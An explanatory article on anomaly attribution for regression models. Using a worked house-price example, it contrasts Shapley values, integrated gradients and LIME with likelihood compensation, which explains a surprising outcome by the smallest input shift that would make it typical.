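# Explaining an unusual case by the change that would make it typical, compared with feature-contribution scores

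## Predictions, deviations and two ways to explain them

A regression model predicts a number from a set of inputs, such as the price of a house from its size and neighbourhood, or the electricity use of an office from the weather and the hour. Sometimes the observed number is far from the prediction, and two kinds of explanation are common. A contribution score is the share of the prediction attributed to one input, usually relative to a reference case. Shapley values, integrated gradients and LIME are the best-known methods of this kind. A correcting shift is the set of changes to the inputs that would make the observed number look typical. Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues at IBM Research proposed one method for finding such a shift, likelihood compensation, in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* (2021). They argue that contribution scores are the wrong tool for explaining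 a surprising observation.

### A house, its prediction and its price

The data are tables. Each row is one case, such as a house, and each column is a feature (an input variable of the model), such as the number of rooms. The model is a function f that takes a row of features x and returns a single number f(x), the prediction. People can later compare the prediction with the observed outcome y.

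Most research on explaining models has dealt with classifiers, which return a category. In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) explain why the approach of that research carries over badly to regression models, which return a number. An explanation of a classifier's output can start from the line dividing "cat" from "not a cat", but a regression model has no such line. Its output usually has a unit, such as dollars or kilowatts, which a good explanation can keep. The researchers also want the user to name a reference value. In their view, asking why an item is worth 1200 dollars is incomplete until the user adds that its usual price is 1000.

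One made-up example will serve from here on. A model predicts house prices with the formula

f = 20 + 4r − 3s

where r is the number of rooms and s is the share of poor households in the neighbourhood. (Both features have counterparts in Boston Housing, a table of 506 districts that appears again and again in this literature.) The unit of price does not matter.

The features, though, are in standardized units. Standardizing a feature means subtracting its average over all houses from the raw value, then dividing by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely values spread. If the average house had 6 rooms and the standard deviation were 1 room, r = 1.5 would mean 7.5 rooms. Zero always means average, so the model predicts 20 for a house that is average on both features.

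A method that searches for small changes to a house depends on this rescaling, because it has to weigh a change in rooms against a change in the share of poor households. There is no natural way to equate one room with a number of percentage points, but a change of one standard deviation in each is at least comparable. Idé and colleagues recommend rescaling the features before the search and converting the answer back, so that the user can read it in rooms.

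Take a house with r = 1.5 and s = −1. It has more rooms and fewer poor neighbours than average, and the model predicts 20 + 6 + 3 = 29. It sold for 21. The deviation is the observed outcome minus the prediction, y − f(x), which here is −8. A twin house with the same features sold for 37.

| | r | s | Prediction f(x) | Observed price y | Deviation y − f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1.5 | −1 | 29 | 21 | −8 |
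| Twin | 1.5 | −1 | 29 | 37 | +8 |

(Anyone who goes on to the original papers should watch the sign. The 2021 paper writes the deviation this way round, while Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, write f(x) − y.)

### How unusual is a gap of 8?

That depends on how far off the model usually is. If it often misses by 8, there is nothing to explain. To make this precise, Idé's group turns the single prediction into a probability distribution. They assume that observed prices scatter around the prediction in a Gaussian bell curve with standard deviation σ, which is roughly the typical size of the model's error. The likelihood of a price y for a house with features x is then

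p(y | x) = (1 / √(2πσ²)) · exp( −(y − f(x))² / (2σ²) )

where the bar reads "given". The likelihood is highest when the price equals the prediction and falls away on both sides. The anomaly score is its negative logarithm:

−ln p(y | x) = (y − f(x))² / (2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²)

Only the first term depends on how far off the prediction was. For the house that sold for 21, the squared deviation is 64, so the term is 32/σ². If σ = 8, the term is 0.5, and about one house in three would sell at least this far from its predicted price. If σ = 2, the term is 8, and roughly one house in 16,000 would. Whoever runs the monitoring picks a threshold in advance and treats a case as an anomaly when its score exceeds it.

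Because the model returns only a number, Idé and Abe estimate σ from other cases with known outcomes. They leave out the case under study and average the squared deviations of the rest, giving more weight to cases that resemble it. If there are too few cases, the user has to set σ to a constant based on prior knowledge. The anomaly score therefore depends on a judgement about how large a normal error is, and changing σ can turn a mildly unusual sale into one that is flagged as an anomaly.

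The Gaussian assumption is weaker than it looks because it applies to the errors, not the outcomes. In the office building that Idé's group studied, electricity use has two peaks, one for night and one for day, so it is not Gaussian. The deviations from the model's predictions have a single peak, which Idé and Abe take as confirming the assumption. This is decent evidence for the middle of the distribution, but outliers are in the tails, and a single peak doesn't show how fast the tails fall off.

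Squaring the deviation removes its sign, so the house that sold for 21 and its twin that sold for 37 get identical anomaly scores. The score can flag both houses, but it can't distinguish a price below the prediction from one above it. The score also measures how unusual the outcome is given the features, rather than how unusual the features are. A mansion with twenty rooms is a rare house, but its anomaly score is low if it sells for about what the model predicts. The example house has unremarkable feature values, 1.5 and −1, and only its price is odd. Similarly, the two most anomalous districts that Idé and Abe picked out in Boston Housing did not necessarily fall in the sparse regions of plots of price against single features.

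### What the user of the model can see

Anyone can read the formula in this example, but real users often cannot read the one behind their predictions. Idé and Abe describe the owner of a large building whose energy system has separate parts for heating and cooling, sensors, and data management, often from different vendors with proprietary technology. The owner may have no first-hand knowledge of the system's prediction model or its training data. Even having the source code may not help if nobody on site understands the algorithm.

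They call this situation "doubly black-box", because the user has neither the model's internals nor its training data. They assume only that the user can send in a row and get a prediction back, easily and as often as needed. With the house model, the user could find out that r = 1.5 and s = −1 give 29, and could try r = 1 or s = 0, but would never see the 4 or the −3 directly. The user would also have to calculate the averages and spreads for standardizing from their own cases.

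The restriction also limits what the user can conclude from a large deviation. Either the model is poor or the case is unusual, and Idé and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell which without the model's internals and the data. Which explanation is of interest depends on the user. Idé and Abe (2023), in *Generative Perturbation Analysis for Probabilistic Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, discuss a Boston outlier much like the example house, with more rooms and fewer low-income neighbours than its price would suggest. A buyer might see a bargain, while a modeller might suspect that the model misjudges the relation between rooms and price, and recheck how the table defines those features.

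### Three questions about one case

Someone who looks at the house that sold for 21 could want to know any of the following.

- Why does the model predict 29?
- Why did the house sell for 21 when the prediction was 29?
- What would have to be different about the house for 21 to be an ordinary price?

In conversation, people tend to ask all of these questions as "why?", and designers of AI products have noticed that this causes problems. Practitioners interviewed for *Questioning the AI* (2020) reported that users ask "why" mostly after something surprises them, and often mean "why this and not what I expected?" One complained about LIME's explanation of a model's prediction that a pair of trousers would not sell. The explanation pointed to the boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have made a difference. The question bank that Liao and colleagues drew up for such users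 lists "Why", "Why not", "What if" and "How to be that" as separate entries, according to *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023).

This does not carry over directly to regression. In those interviews, the surprise is usually a model output that differs from what the person expected. A deviation is instead a difference between the outcome and the model's prediction, and the person may have had no expectation at all.

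The office building, which is in India, is the clearest example of how the answers can differ. Idé and colleagues had a month of hourly readings and a model with 12 inputs, all of them about the weather or the time. Around October 19, a Thursday, electricity use departed sharply from the predictions. The model predicted what it did because its inputs described a Thursday with certain weather. Actual use was different because October 19 was a national holiday and many workers were off, which none of the 12 inputs recorded. For the readings to look normal, the main thing that would have had to change was the day of the week, which the correcting shift moved towards Saturday and Sunday. The day of the week did not cause the deviation, but the shift was a good enough clue for the researchers to conclude that the building had no fault and that the model lacked a proper calendar.

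The same is true of the house. Contribution scores explain why the model predicts 29. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines them as distributing credit or blame for a prediction among the features. They will show that the model predicts a higher price for this house than for an average one because it has many rooms and few poor neighbours, with rooms counting for more. This explanation describes the model. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading such scores as causal effects, so it does not establish that adding a room would raise what buyers pay. It also applies word for word to the twin, which has the same features and the same prediction.

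It is harder to explain why the house sold for 21. If the table is accurate, the house and its twin match on every feature it records, including rooms and neighbours, yet their prices differ by 16. The difference must then come from something outside the table, such as a damp cellar, a hurried seller or rivalry between two bidders. The table could also be wrong, for example because somebody counted a landing as a bedroom. The formula alone cannot determine the cause, and an explanation built from r and s can at best suggest where to look.

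The correcting shift is the change in a house's features that would make its price typical. For the house that sold for 21, the shift will be towards fewer rooms, more poor neighbours, or both. For the twin that sold for 37, it will be towards more rooms, fewer poor neighbours, or both. Ide (2024), in *Computing Input Responsibility Scores in Black-Box Anomaly Detection*, describes the shift as the "work" needed to bring a case back to normal. On a graph with rooms along the bottom and price up the side, the deviation is the vertical gap between the house and the model's line, and the shift is the horizontal gap. The first house's price stays fixed at 21 while its features change, so the shift does not show a seller who had hoped for 29 how to get that price.

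*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) lists feature importance, which includes contribution scores, as a common technique for explaining both why a model made a prediction and why that prediction differs from what the user expected. Idé's group objects to using it for both. Their own alternative is inherently difficult because it involves what they call an inverse problem. The model easily gets from a house to a price, but getting from a price back to a house is harder because many combinations of rooms and neighbours lead to a prediction of 21, and a method needs some reason to choose one of them.

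## What a contribution score measures

Contribution scores avoid the inverse problem because they only require predicting a price from a house, which is the easy direction. With integrated gradients and Shapley values, a feature's score is its share of the gap between this prediction and a reference prediction. With LIME, the score is a slope that measures how fast the prediction changes as the feature changes. The share and the slope can have opposite signs for the same feature of the same house.

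### Integrated gradients

The user first picks a baseline x⁰, such as the average house. Imagine turning that house gradually into the actual one, with every feature moving in a straight line from its old value to its new value. At each point on the way, the model has a slope for each feature. The score of feature i is the distance the feature moves, multiplied by its average slope along the way:

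IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x⁰ + α(x − x⁰)) dα

Here ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope for feature i, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case.

In the house model, the slopes are the same everywhere, +4 for rooms (r) and −3 for poor households (s). The house being explained has an r 1.5 above that of the average house, so r contributes 1.5 × 4 = +6. Its s is 1 below average, so s contributes −1 × −3 = +3.

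The two scores add up to 9, the difference between the prediction of 29 and the baseline prediction of 20. For any smooth model, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x⁰). This is why each score is called a share and has the same unit as the prediction.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the features are the players, and they join one at a time. Before any feature has joined, the output is the average prediction over a set of background houses. Adding rooms means setting r to 1.5 in all those houses and averaging again. The change in the average is what rooms contribute in that order, and the Shapley value is the mean contribution over all possible orders:

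φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and S runs over every set of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the average prediction when the features in S are fixed at the case's values and the others vary as in the background data. The fraction in front is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

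The average prediction is 20. Fixing rooms at the house's value raises it to 26, and then doing the same for poor households raises it to 29. In the other order, the prediction goes from 20 to 23 to 29. Rooms add 6 and poor households add 3 in either order.

The order matters only when features interact. Suppose the model had an extra term, −2rs, so that rooms are worth more where there are few poor households. The prediction for the house becomes 32. With the average house as the only background house, rooms add 6 if they come first and 9 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 7.5. Poor households add 3 if they come first and 6 if they come second, averaging 4.5. The two values sum to 12, which is the house's prediction of 32 minus the average house's 20. The sum rule is the same as before, except that the average prediction over the background houses replaces the baseline's prediction.

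The usual version in the SHAP software fills in the missing features while ignoring the values of those already fixed. Even if large houses in poor areas are very rare, the calculation includes the model's predicted prices for them. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example in which two features always have equal values. Two models can then agree on every case that could occur and still get different SHAP scores.

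### LIME

LIME draws random points close to the case, typically about a thousand, and gets the model's prediction for each. It then fits a linear model to those predictions by minimizing

(1/N) Σₙ ( f(x[n]) − β₀ − Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ[n] )² + ν Σᵢ |βᵢ|

and reports the coefficients βᵢ as scores. The last term is a penalty that pushes small coefficients to exactly zero, which keeps the explanation short. With a negligible penalty and points very close to the case, each βᵢ estimates the model's slope there. Decision trees are an awkward case, since their predictions change in steps and the true slope is zero almost everywhere. The fitted slope then depends on how widely the points spread.

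For the house, the scores are +4 and −3, in units of price per standard deviation of the feature. These scores are not required to add up to any particular quantity, so their sum of 1 has no meaning.

| Method | Rooms | Poor households | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (average house as baseline) | +6 | +3 | 9 = 29 − 20 |
| Shapley values | +6 | +3 | 9 = 29 − 20 |
| LIME (negligible penalty) | +4 | −3 | no meaning |

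The scores for poor households have opposite signs, and both are correct. The house has fewer poor neighbours than average, which raises its predicted price by 3, while adding poor neighbours would lower the predicted price. None of the formulas contains the observed price y.

A feature can get a non-zero score even when it has no relation to price. Suppose surveyors sometimes count landings as bedrooms, and another column records the number of landings. A good model will subtract that number to correct the bedroom count. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs that Shapley values, integrated gradients and LIME all give suppressors non-zero scores. The paper lists counterfactual explanations alongside these methods, so explaining a case by changes does not remove the problem.

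### The choice of baseline

The baseline could instead be a larger house in the same neighbourhood, with r = 2 and s = −1, for which the model predicts 31. The score for poor households would then be 0, and the score for rooms would change from +6 to −2, even though the case and the model are the same and the slope for rooms is still +4.

Idé and Abe built a test function, f = 2 cos(πx₁) cos(πx₂), to show how much the scores can depend on this choice. At the point (½, 0), the two features get four different pairs of scores, each correct by its own definition. Integrated gradients gives (−2, 0) with a baseline of (0, 0), and (−2/3, 8/3) with a baseline of (0, 1). The Shapley values are (0, 0), and LIME gives (−2π, 0).

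Shapley values have the same dependence, through the background data. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, consider the function x₁ − x₂² at the point (16, 4). The Shapley value of x₂ is −3 if the background data spreads x₂ evenly between 2 and 5, but +12 if the range is 2 to 8. The slope for x₂ is −8 in both cases.

Depending on a baseline need not be a defect. Someone who asks why this house is worth less than the one next door has already named the baseline, as Letzgus and colleagues recommend, and a different baseline would answer a different question. Choosing a baseline is harder when nobody has a particular comparison in mind. For example, the Indian office building has separate night and day peaks, so it is unclear what a default hour would be.

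One remedy is to compute integrated gradients for many baselines drawn from the data and average the results, which gives expected integrated gradients. The scores then add up to f(x) minus the average prediction, as Shapley values do. But Idé and Abe point out that this requires the distribution of the data, which the building owner in their example does not have. It also no longer compares the case with anything near it. LIME needs neither a baseline nor training data.

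### How the three methods are related

Idé and Abe proved two results that connect these scores. One is that Shapley values and expected integrated gradients agree up to second order. Near the case, a smooth model can be written as a sum of linear terms, second-order terms (squares and products of two features), and higher-order terms. The two methods treat the linear and second-order terms identically and can differ only on the higher-order ones.

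The model with the extra term −2rs shows why. For the house, that term adds 3 to the prediction, a joint effect of rooms and poor households. The Shapley calculation gives the whole 3 to whichever feature comes second. Each comes second in half the orders, so each gets 1.5 on average. In integrated gradients, the slope for rooms rises steadily from 4 at the baseline to 6 at the house. Its average is 5, so the score for rooms is 1.5 × 5 = 7.5, which is again the original 6 plus 1.5. Averaging along the line therefore splits the joint effect in half, just as averaging over orders does.

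The two averages can differ when the function has a third-order term. For example, if f = r²s and both features move from 0 to 1, the Shapley values are both ½, while integrated gradients gives ⅔ to r and ⅓ to s.

The other result is that LIME is the derivative of integrated gradients as the baseline approaches the case. If the baseline is the house itself, every share is zero because there is no gap to divide. But the share of rooms in the house model is 4(r − r⁰), which grows at a rate of 4 as r moves away from the baseline. On a curved model, that rate is the average slope along the path plus a term proportional to the distance from the baseline. As the baseline approaches the case, that term vanishes and the average slope becomes the slope at the case. The result applies to LIME with a vanishing penalty and a very small neighbourhood, which idealizes how people use it.

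### When a positive score misleads

Lowering a feature that has a positive contribution can raise the prediction. Here rooms contributes +6 and poor households +3. Lowering rooms would bring the prediction down towards the sale price, but lowering s, the poor-households feature, from −1 to −2 raises the prediction from 29 to 32.

In a linear model, the reader can correct the mistake by dividing each share by the distance from the baseline. For poor households, 3 / (−1) = −3, which is the slope. This does not work in a curved model. Suppose buyers in another town pay extra for both very new and very old houses, and the model is f = 20 + 2a², where a is the house's standardized age. The average of a² is 1, so the average prediction is 22.

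| Age a | Prediction | Shapley value | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 28 | +6 | −8 |
| −1 | 22 | 0 | −4 |
| 0 | 20 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 22 | 0 | +4 |
| 2 | 28 | +6 | +8 |

The newest and oldest houses both get a score of +6, but lowering the age lowers the prediction for the old house and raises it for the new one, to 38 at a = −3. Dividing the score by the distance from the baseline can also give the wrong slope. With integrated gradients and an old house at a = 3 as the baseline, the new house gets a score of 28 − 38 = −10 over a distance of −5. Dividing gives a slope of +2, but the slope at the house is −8.

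Scores of zero can also mislead. At a = −1 and a = 1, age has a score of zero even though it is the only feature in the model and the prediction is changing with age at both points. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) has more examples, including regression models, in which the only relevant feature gets a SHAP score of 0.

The slope in the last column gives the right direction for small changes, but not the point where the curve turns. If the owner of the new house follows the slope by increasing a from −2, the prediction falls until a = 0 and then rises again.

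*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same U shape to distinguish a feature's importance from its direction. It defines importance as the average absolute value of the feature's SHAP scores over many cases, and direction as the feature's coefficient in a linear model fitted to the predictions. If the feature is spread symmetrically around the bottom of the U, its importance can be arbitrarily large while its direction is exactly zero.

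They then tested how often this matters in practice by training random forests on seven tables and examining the features that SHAP ranked highest. In the Bike Sharing data, 36% of these top features had no clear direction, meaning the confidence interval for the coefficient included zero. The figure was 19% for Air Quality, 12% for California Housing and zero for two of the other tables. An interval that includes zero can also reflect a weak effect or too little data, so these percentages don't measure how many features are U-shaped. They also describe whole tables, whereas a reader with one unusual house wants to know the direction for that house.

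Plotting the scores of many cases against the feature would expose the U shape. The plot is reliable if the model is additive, meaning it is a sum of separate functions of one feature each. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) show in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* how the plot can fail when the model is not additive. In their heart-disease example, the SHAP scores for age rise with age among similar patients, but making one of those patients older lowers the predicted risk. Changing the patient's age also changes the scores of other features, which the plot does not show. They propose varying the age of each similar patient directly and drawing the largest and smallest resulting changes as a band around the plotted scores. When the band is wide, the doctor should not read the plot as the effect of age.

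### The impossibility theorems

In the examples so far, readers could check the scores against the formula. A user who has only the scores must infer the model's behaviour from them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) that such inferences can fail to improve on guessing.

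Their main theorem covers every method that has two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness is the sum rule. Linearity means that in an additive model, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. The theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP, but not LIME.

The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously in an interval around the case, and some of the baseline data lie outside that interval.
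- The class of possible models is rich enough. It must contain models that behave in any of the ways in question inside the interval and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

The scores cannot reliably distinguish between any two behaviours near the case, such as a prediction that rises with the feature and one that falls. For any score, the class contains both a rising model and a falling model that receive it. Whatever rule a user applies to the scores, even one that takes the baseline into account, the worst-case chance of correctly recognizing a rising model plus the worst-case chance of correctly recognizing a falling one is at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

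The house-age model illustrates the idea of the proof. With a single feature, the sum rule alone fixes the score at f(x) minus the average prediction. If we raise the model's predictions for old houses until the average is 34, but leave them unchanged for ages near −2, the new house's score changes from +6 to −6. Changing predictions far from a case can therefore give it any score, whatever the model does near the case.

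This rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that the scores mislead for the models people train, since the worst case may be rare. In one of two replies to this objection, Bilodeau and colleagues analysed a family of very simple models, f = axⁿ − x with a drawn from a bell curve. They found that, under a condition on the baseline, the score and the slope at x = 1 differ in sign between 25% and 50% of the time.

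They also ran experiments on five tables and three image collections. For each, they trained ten neural networks, took 20 test cases, and moved each feature up and down by a tenth of its range to see how the prediction changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere, both at telling whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the model was sensitive to it. Plain slopes and LIME did much better on some of the tables. This is evidence that the problem is not confined to contrived models, but four of the five tables were classification tasks, and the only one with a numerical outcome was about the age of abalone, a shellfish.

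The theorem does not apply in several cases. If the model is linear, the scores identify its behaviour. If the user cares only about very small changes, the slope is reliable wherever the model is differentiable. The theorem also does not cover a feature with only a few distinct values or a baseline that lies entirely within the interval of interest.

The user can also skip the scores and query the model at the changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries it takes to check whether a model reacts to any of ten features, assuming a limit on how steep the model can be. With about 20,000 queries, a user would detect more than 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features examined together. For a single feature of one house, a handful may be enough, and the building owner can make as many as needed.

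### Simple models and complex ones

Two linear pieces outside the interval are enough for Bilodeau's theorem to apply. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) plays down the result, arguing that nobody should expect a linear summary to capture a highly non-linear model, but this overstates how complex the model has to be. The paper's own theorems concern very simple functions with one group of correlated features, where scores for single features also fail, and it proposes scoring groups of features instead.

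Correlated features cause a separate problem when people retrain a model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a machine-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In 20 retrainings on the same data, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and debt-to-income ratio first the other half. Each ranking is correct for its own model, so a user should hesitate to treat either as a fact about borrowers.

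The broadest extension is *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, which Günther and colleagues revised in November 2026. They call an explanation uninformative if it rules out no patterns of predictions on other cases beyond those the user could already rule out from knowing the type of model.

SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The scores depend only on the average prediction and on predictions for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the case. A deep enough tree can put all other cases in tiny boxes that exclude those inputs, and give them any prediction. This also applies to additive models built from such trees, even though SHAP works best on additive models. The score reveals the value of a feature's function at r = 1.5 but not at r = 1.49. No finite number of additional explanations solves this problem.

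SHAP scores become informative if the user knows that the tree's depth is limited. The models people use do have limited depth, which favors SHAP, but the definition counts scores as informative even if they narrow the possibilities only slightly. Günther and colleagues leave open how much an explanation reveals, and they accept that uninformative scores can still be useful hints when exploring data or debugging code.

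This theorem also applies to slopes, which Bilodeau's theorem does not cover. Slopes are uninformative for differentiable models in general, and become informative only if the slope itself cannot change too abruptly. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation for a classifier can be uninformative for a complex model if it is just some input with a different label. The nearest such input is informative about any model, because every input closer to the case must have the original label. The search methods that people use in practice do not guarantee finding the nearest one.

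## The shift that restores a good fit

A classifier's output can be explained by finding the nearest input with a different label. In regression, the equivalent is the nearest input for which the model predicts the observed outcome. Likelihood compensation searches for that input while holding the observed price fixed, and scores each feature by how far that feature moves. Idé and colleagues introduced the method in 2021, and Idé and Abe extended it in 2023.

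### The shift for the house

The example house, with r = 1.5 and s = −1, sold for 21 instead of the predicted 29. The model predicts 21 for every house that satisfies

20 + 4r − 3s = 21

On a chart with rooms on one axis and poor households on the other, these houses form a straight line, and the example house lies some way off it. The shortest route to a line meets it at a right angle. Here that means moving in the direction of the model's slopes, w = (4, −3), or in exactly the opposite direction. Moving by c times w changes the prediction by c(4² + 3²) = 25c. The prediction has to fall by 8, so c = −8/25, and the shift is

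δ = −8(4, −3)/25 = (−1.28, +0.96)

The shifted house has r = 0.22 and s = −0.04, and the model predicts 20 + 0.88 + 0.12 = 21 for it. If a standard deviation is one room, the shift takes the house from 7.5 rooms to about 6.2. In their slides for the 2021 paper, Idé and colleagues read a positive shift in temperature to mean that the temperature was too low for the observed outcome. By the same reading, this house had too many rooms and too few poor households for a price of 21.

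The twin sold for 37, so its prediction has to rise by 8 and both signs of the shift flip. The shift is (+1.28, −0.96), which means the twin has too few rooms and too many poor households for a price of 37.

When only one feature changes, the shift is the deviation divided by that feature's slope. Changing the rooms feature alone would take a shift of −8/4 = −2, and changing the poor households feature alone would take 8/3 ≈ +2.67. All three shifts would make 21 an ordinary price, but the combined shift is the shortest, with a length of 1.6.

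The model's predictions serve as the standard of what is typical. Idé and Abe justify this by assuming that the training data came from normal conditions. When the model leaves out a relevant factor, such as holidays in the office building example, the shift reflects that omission as much as anything unusual about the case.

### What the method minimizes

In general, likelihood compensation looks for the δ that minimizes

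[y − f(x + δ)]² / (2σ²) + (λ/2) Σᵢ δᵢ² + ν Σᵢ |δᵢ|

The first term is the part of the anomaly score that depends on the deviation, calculated for the shifted house. With σ = 2, it is 8 before the shift and 0 once the model predicts 21. The search keeps σ fixed at its value for the original house. Otherwise, it could make the price look less surprising by moving the house to a region where the model often makes large errors.

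This term is zero for every house on the line, so it doesn't determine a shift by itself. The second term, the L2 penalty, grows with the square of the shift's length, so even a tiny λ selects the nearest point on the line.

The third term, the L1 penalty, keeps the list of shifted features short, as it does for LIME's slopes. Idé and colleagues combine the two penalties because an L1 penalty alone tends to pick one of several correlated features at random. Suppose the table also listed floor area, and the model had a slope of 4 for both rooms and floor area. To lower the prediction by 8, their shifts would have to add up to −2. The L1 penalty is the same whether the whole shift is in rooms or in floor area, while the L2 penalty is lowest when each shifts by −1.

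Together, the penalties encode a prior belief that shifts are small and mostly zero. The researchers note that a user could add other constraints, such as a penalty on shifts into regions that are impossible in practice. Without such a constraint, a shift could give a house a negative number of rooms.

Ide (2024) argues in *Explaining what went wrong*, a lecture at Columbia University, that this method is less ad hoc than LIME because it uses the same likelihood as the model's training. That is true of models trained to minimize squared errors, but the owner of a black-box model may not know how the vendor trained it.

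### Estimating the usual size of an error

In symbols, the weighted average over other cases that gives σ is

σ² = Σₙ kₙ [yₙ − f(xₙ)]² / Σₙ kₙ

The two versions of the method define the similarity weight kₙ differently. In the 2021 version, the weight follows a bell curve and falls almost to zero for distant cases. The 2023 version adds a constant to the bell curve, and Idé and Abe suggest a value of about 5 or more for standardized data. The bell curve is never higher than 1, so with a constant of 5 or more, the most similar case counts at most 1.2 times as much as the least similar one.

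Suppose only three other sales are available.

| Other house | Distance from the case | Deviation | Weight (2021) | Weight (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | +1 | 0.88 | 5.88 |
| B | 1 | −2 | 0.61 | 5.61 |
| C | 3 | +5 | 0.01 | 5.01 |

The 2021 weights give σ ≈ 1.5, because they give house C very little weight. The 2023 weights give σ ≈ 3.1. Idé and Abe added the constant because σ varied so much between cases that their shifts were hard to compare. The drawback is that σ becomes close to an overall average, even if the model is much more accurate for some kinds of house than for others.

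Because the method treats the price as a noisy quantity, the recorded price does not have to be exact. But Idé and Abe consider the problem ill-posed for any attribution method when the error is far larger than the assumed noise. This limitation matters to users because a typing error is one of the first things to suspect when a price looks odd. If a clerk typed 21 instead of 31, the true deviation is +2 and the correct shift is (+0.32, −0.24). The method would still report (−1.28, +0.96), with no sign of a typing error.

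### A formula for linear models

For a linear model with only the L2 penalty, there is an exact solution. Write e for the deviation y − f(x). Shifting the features by δ changes the prediction by w·δ, the sum of each slope times its feature's shift, so a deviation of e − w·δ remains. The method then minimizes

(e − w·δ)² / (2σ²) + (λ/2)‖δ‖²

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to δ is zero, which gives

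λδ = w(e − w·δ)/σ²

The left side is the penalty's pull back towards zero, and the right side is the pull of the remaining deviation. Idé and Abe derive the same balance for a curved function in the appendix to their paper on generative perturbation analysis.

The right side is w multiplied by a number, so δ must also be a multiple of w. Substituting δ = cw gives cλσ² = e − c‖w‖², and solving for c gives

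δ = w·e / (‖w‖² + λσ²)

As λ approaches zero, this becomes the shortest shift described earlier. Each feature moves in proportion to its slope, which is the number LIME would report. All the features share one multiplier that has the sign of the deviation, so the slope and the deviation together determine the direction in which each feature moves. A feature that the model ignores has a slope of zero and does not move.

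With a larger λ or σ, the shift stops short of the line:

| λ | σ | Rooms | Poor households | Prediction after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | any | −1.28 | +0.96 | 21.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −1.19 | +0.89 | 21.6 |
| 0.5 | 8 | −0.56 | +0.42 | 25.5 |

It makes some sense for noise to shrink the shift, since a price of 21 is less surprising when σ is large. But Idé and Abe also interpret the result as the input at which the case would have been normal, and the last row does not fit that description well. The predicted price for the shifted house is still 4.5 above the sale price, which is a small error when σ = 8 but more than half of the original deviation. A user can check this by querying the model once with the shifted house.

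Choosing the penalties also takes some judgment. Idé and colleagues recommend a λ between 0 and 1, and in their experiments they adjusted it to put the shifts on about the same scale as LIME's scores. Matching the scales makes bar charts easier to compare but has no deeper justification, because a LIME score is a slope and a shift is a distance. They say the user has to tune ν by hand to suit the application. For the office building, they used λ = 0.5 and ν = 0.1, based on how many features the building experts wanted to see and on what scale. The signs of the shifts and the ranking of the features are therefore easier to trust than the exact sizes of the shifts.

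### How the search works

A user of a black-box model doesn't know the slopes and can't solve for δ directly. Likelihood compensation instead approaches the answer in small steps:

1. Start with a random δ close to zero.
2. Estimate the model's slopes β at the current point x + δ by querying the model.
3. Calculate φ = (1 − κλ)δ + κβ[y − f(x + δ)]/σ², where κ is the step size.
4. Move each component of φ towards zero by κν, and set it to zero if it is already closer than that. The result is the new δ.
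5. Repeat from step 2 until δ stops changing.

Step 3 moves the features to bring the prediction closer to the observed price. The move is larger when the deviation is large or the slopes are steep. The factor 1 − κλ applies the L2 penalty, and Step 4 applies the L1 penalty. Idé and colleagues started with κ = 0.1 and multiplied it by 0.98 after every round.

With σ = 2, λ = 0.5 and ν = 0.1, the search for the house begins like this:

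| Round | Rooms | Poor households | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 29.0 |
| 1 | −0.79 | +0.59 | 24.1 |
| 2 | −1.04 | +0.78 | 22.5 |
| 3 | −1.13 | +0.84 | 22.0 |
| Exact minimum | −1.19 | +0.84 | 21.7 |

In the first round, the deviation is −8 and the slopes are 4 and −3, so step 3 gives φ = 0.1 × (4, −3) × (−8)/4 = (−0.8, +0.6). Step 4 then moves each component towards zero by 0.01.

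A stronger L1 penalty would change the explanation. Once ν reaches 2, the component for poor households is exactly zero, and the only shift left is −1.33 in rooms. This explanation is simpler, but the prediction falls only to 23.7.

The step size also has to suit the model. If σ were 1, the first step would take the prediction from 29 to about 9, far past the target of 21. The search would then swing back and forth until the steps shrank enough for it to settle. This does no lasting harm in a linear model, but in a nonlinear one it could carry the search to a distant part of the model and give an answer that is no longer near the case.

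Ide (2023) has published code for likelihood compensation, LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values, so users can run them all on the same case. Idé and Abe report that IBM has also included likelihood compensation in a commercial product.

### Where the search stops

Without the penalties, the step is the deviation multiplied by the slope, so the search stops when either reaches zero. If the deviation is zero, the model now predicts the observed outcome. If the slope is zero, the search has reached a peak, valley or flat stretch, where small changes to the features no longer help.

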